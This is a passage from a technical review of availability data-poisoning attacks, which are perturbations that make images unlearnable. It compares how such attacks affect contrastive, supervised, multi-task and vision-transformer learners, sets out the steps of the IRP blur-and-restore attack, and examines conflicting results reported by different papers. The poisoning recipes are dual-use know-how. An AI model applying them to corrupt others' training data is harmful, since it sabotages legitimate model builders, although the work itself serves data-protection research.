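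On CIFAR-10, every contrastive algorithm stays above chance accuracy under every attack, while supervised training falls below it. Contrastive learning's advantage is at most ten points on CIFAR-100 and nearly disappears on ImageNet-100, although Wang, Zhu and Gao report only two attacks there.

These figures are upper limits on robustness, because a stronger attack could lower any of them. Researchers have also spent longer on supervised attacks, so attacks on contrastive learners may have more room to improve. The CIFAR-10 advantage is the best evidence that the learners themselves differ, but a better attack could still remove it.

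### Whether attacks on contrastive learning have to be slow

A data owner can avoid the long running times of CP by using targeted AAP. Liu, Backes and Zhang ran it on CIFAR-10 in 1.5 hours, and it kept the accuracy of the contrastive algorithms below 49%.

Huang, Styborski and colleagues go further with an attack that trains no network at all. Imperfect Restoration Poisoning (IRP) starts from CUDA's class-wise blur and partly reverses it:

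1. For each class $c$, draw a small random filter $R_c$ and blur every image of the class with it.
2. Cut the blurred images into patches. For each patch $\eta$, record the original value $y$ of the pixel at its centre.
3. Find the weights that best recover the original pixels of that class:
$$\hat{\alpha}_c = \arg\min_{\alpha}\sum \left(y-\alpha^\top\eta\right)^2$$
4. Use these weights as a second filter $A_c$, apply it to the blurred images, and release the result.

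A single filter cannot undo the blur completely. The restored images look sharper but keep fine distortions specific to their class. IRP scores 0.78 and CUDA 0.56 on a common measure of similarity to the original image, where 1 means identical.

On CIFAR-10, IRP reduces accuracy to 10.4% for supervised training and 43.2% for SimCLR. On ImageNet-100, it reduces accuracy to 2.0% for supervised training and to between 7.8% and 11.6% for the contrastive algorithms, compared with 71% to 76% when they train on clean data. IRP still harms supervised training more, but it shows that an effective attack on contrastive learning needs neither a contrastive loss nor long optimisation. The comparison with CP is imperfect because the filters exceed the 8/255 budget.

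### Papers that disagree about the same attack

How robust contrastive learning appears depends partly on the paper. The table compares the SimCLR accuracies, in percent, that two groups reported for the same attacks.

| Poison | CIFAR-10, Wang, Zhu and Gao | CIFAR-10, Liu, Backes and Zhang | CIFAR-100, Wang, Zhu and Gao | CIFAR-100, Liu, Backes and Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP, made with SimCLR | 38.7 | 38.7 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
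| CP, made with BYOL | 39.3 | 47.2 | 29.7 | 10.2 |
| TUE, made with SimCLR | 48.1 | 47.5 | 16.9 | 55.4 |
| AUE | 52.4 | 59.0 | 13.6 | 61.1 |
| Error-maximising, targeted | 48.4 | 75.3 | 25.6 | 26.2 |
| AAP, targeted | 39.1 | 42.9 | 20.1 | 18.3 |

The victims' training settings explain little of these differences. Both groups train a ResNet-18 with SimCLR for 1,000 epochs, using the same optimiser, learning rate and temperature, then train the linear classifier for 100 epochs, lowering its learning rate at the same three points. Wang, Zhu and Gao train that classifier on poisoned images. Liu, Backes and Zhang probably do too, since they assume that the victim has only poisoned data, but they do not say so directly, and they do not list the victim's augmentations. The two groups' results for CP made with SimCLR agree closely, which suggests that their victims behave alike and that the poisons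 are the likelier source of the differences.

The largest conflict between results, 47 points, is for AUE on CIFAR-100. Wang, Zhu and Gao made this noise with augmentations at full strength, while Liu, Backes and Zhang don't report the strength they used. Liu, Backes and Zhang's version harmed SimCLR less than ordinary error-minimising noise did (61.1% accuracy against 55.3%), which would be strange if the augmentations had worked as intended. Their augmentations may have been too weak. On CIFAR-10, Liu, Backes and Zhang's 59.0% falls between Wang, Zhu and Gao's results at strengths 0.2 and 0.4, and the recommended strength for that dataset is 0.6.

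But the two groups' results for TUE on CIFAR-100 also conflict, and AUE's augmentation setting cannot explain that. Both groups found that AUE and TUE cut supervised accuracy on CIFAR-100 below 7%, so neither simply trained on the wrong images, and the cause remains unknown.

**Targeted error-maximising noise** shows the opposite pattern, with results that agree closely on CIFAR-100 but differ by 27 points on CIFAR-10. Huang, Styborski and colleagues measured 75.8% on CIFAR-10, almost the same as Liu, Backes and Zhang's figure. A clean probe could explain one of these high figures, but it would not explain both well if Liu, Backes and Zhang used a poisoned probe.

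Wang, Zhu and Gao's lower figure seems stable within their code. They ran targeted AAP with the strength of its crops, colour shifts and greying set to zero, which makes it nearly the same attack. SimCLR reached 52.3%. The groups may have used different crafting networks or target classes, but the papers do not give enough detail to check.

Small changes to the victim's augmentation may also matter. In Liu, Backes and Zhang's defence tests, adding Cutout lowered contrastive accuracy under this noise to 57.5%, whereas Wang, Zhu and Gao saw almost no change from Cutout. Liu, Backes and Zhang label these tests as SimCLR, but the undefended accuracies for all five poisons match the BYOL column of their main table, so it is unclear which algorithm they defended.

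Transferable Poisoning may exist in two versions. Wang, Zhu and Gao describe it as CP combined with adversarial poisoning, while Liu, Backes and Zhang now describe it as using error-minimising noise for both losses. This difference could explain why the first group found 14.8% supervised accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the second found 37.3%.

These conflicts directly affect the robustness claim. On CIFAR-100 under AUE, Liu, Backes and Zhang find SimCLR 58 points ahead of supervised training, while Wang, Zhu and Gao find it 7 points ahead.

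### Vision transformers

Most of the evidence comes from ResNet-18 encoders and images 32 pixels wide. Tests of contrastive victims with other architectures mostly use convolutional networks such as VGG-19 and DenseNet-121. Vision transformers, which split an image into patches and learn how the patches relate, appear mainly in experiments where the victim trains with labels.

Huang, Styborski and colleagues trained a small vision transformer on images poisoned with IRP, but only with adversarial training. Its CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 47.8% to 35.4%, while a ResNet-18's fell from 89.6% to 32.2%. The transformer lost less accuracy, but it had learned much less from clean images.

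*When Priors Backfire* tested transformers pretrained on clean ImageNet images, and at least one kept over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on images with TUE noise. Pretraining may explain this more than the transformer architecture does. A ResNet-18 trained on the same kind of poisoned data reached 10.7% from random weights, 49.0% after pretraining on photographs of house numbers, and 82.3% after pretraining on CIFAR-100. All of these models trained with the labels of the poisoned images, so a supervised learner can also resist a poison that was not made for its starting weights.

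### Several tasks at once

Supervised training can resist supervised poisons when the task changes. In *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) trained a single ResNet-based model on Taskonomy, a collection of indoor scenes labelled for many tasks. The model had to recognise the type of scene, find keypoints, estimate distances and divide the image into regions. Error-minimising noise, autoregressive noise and the one-pixel shortcut all had little effect on its performance.

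Ye and colleagues attribute this to conflicts between the tasks, since noise that lowers one loss may not lower another. They add that patterns tied to a class are useful only for classification. For example, a pattern that identifies a kitchen is little help in judging how far away the table is. Like SimCLR, the multi-task model is trained on an objective that the poison does not satisfy, but it learns from labels throughout.

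They also propose a way to measure how much a model can still learn from poisoned data. For the weights $\theta_l$ of one layer at training epoch $t$, they compute the largest change in training loss that a small change $v$ to those weights can cause:

$$\text{SAL}(\theta_l,\epsilon,t)=\max_{\lVert v\rVert\le\epsilon}\left|\mathcal{L}(\theta_l+v)-\mathcal{L}(\theta_l)\right|$$

A parameter counts as learnable if this value exceeds a threshold taken from clean training. The "unlearnable distance" is the average number of learnable parameters in poisoned training divided by the number in clean training. A low distance should mean the poison has largely stopped the model from learning.

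For error-minimising noise, the distance is 0.19 with a ResNet-18 and 1.57 with a vision transformer. Ye and colleagues conclude from this that it is harder to protect data against stronger models. For the other two poisons, however, their table divides every network's count by the ResNet-18's clean count, which appears to be an error. Dividing by each network's own clean count raises the transformer's distance from 0.58 to 1.69 for error-maximising noise and from 0.82 to 2.36 for the one-pixel shortcut. It also removes the opposite trend they report for error-maximising noise on transformers.

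Even the corrected values do not show that the transformer would classify clean images well. On ImageNet-100, synthetic separable noise has a distance of 1.80, yet the poisoned ResNet-18 reaches only 4.4% accuracy.

### DINO, masked autoencoders and image-text training

None of the availability attack papers discussed here tests DINO or masked autoencoders, two common ways to pretrain vision transformers without labels. But *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey of protective perturbations, lists a 2024 attack on multimodal contrastive learning, which trains a model to match images with text.

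DINO trains a student network on one crop of an image to match a slowly updated teacher's output on another crop. This is similar to BYOL, so CP made with BYOL might well transfer to it, although a transformer could respond differently to the noise.

A masked autoencoder hides most of an image and learns to fill in the missing parts, rather than matching two views. The budget limits how much the noise can affect its loss. A poison value of 8 contributes at most $8^2 = 64$ to the squared error of a pixel, whereas CIFAR-10 pixel values have a variance of about 4,000. Predicting the noise perfectly would remove less than 2% of the error that comes from guessing the average colour. This fits Chen, Luo and Li's earlier finding that an easy added signal harmed a contrastive encoder far more than a network that had to rebuild the image. However, some masked autoencoders rescale each patch before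 computing the loss, which would give the noise much more weight in smooth areas such as sky.
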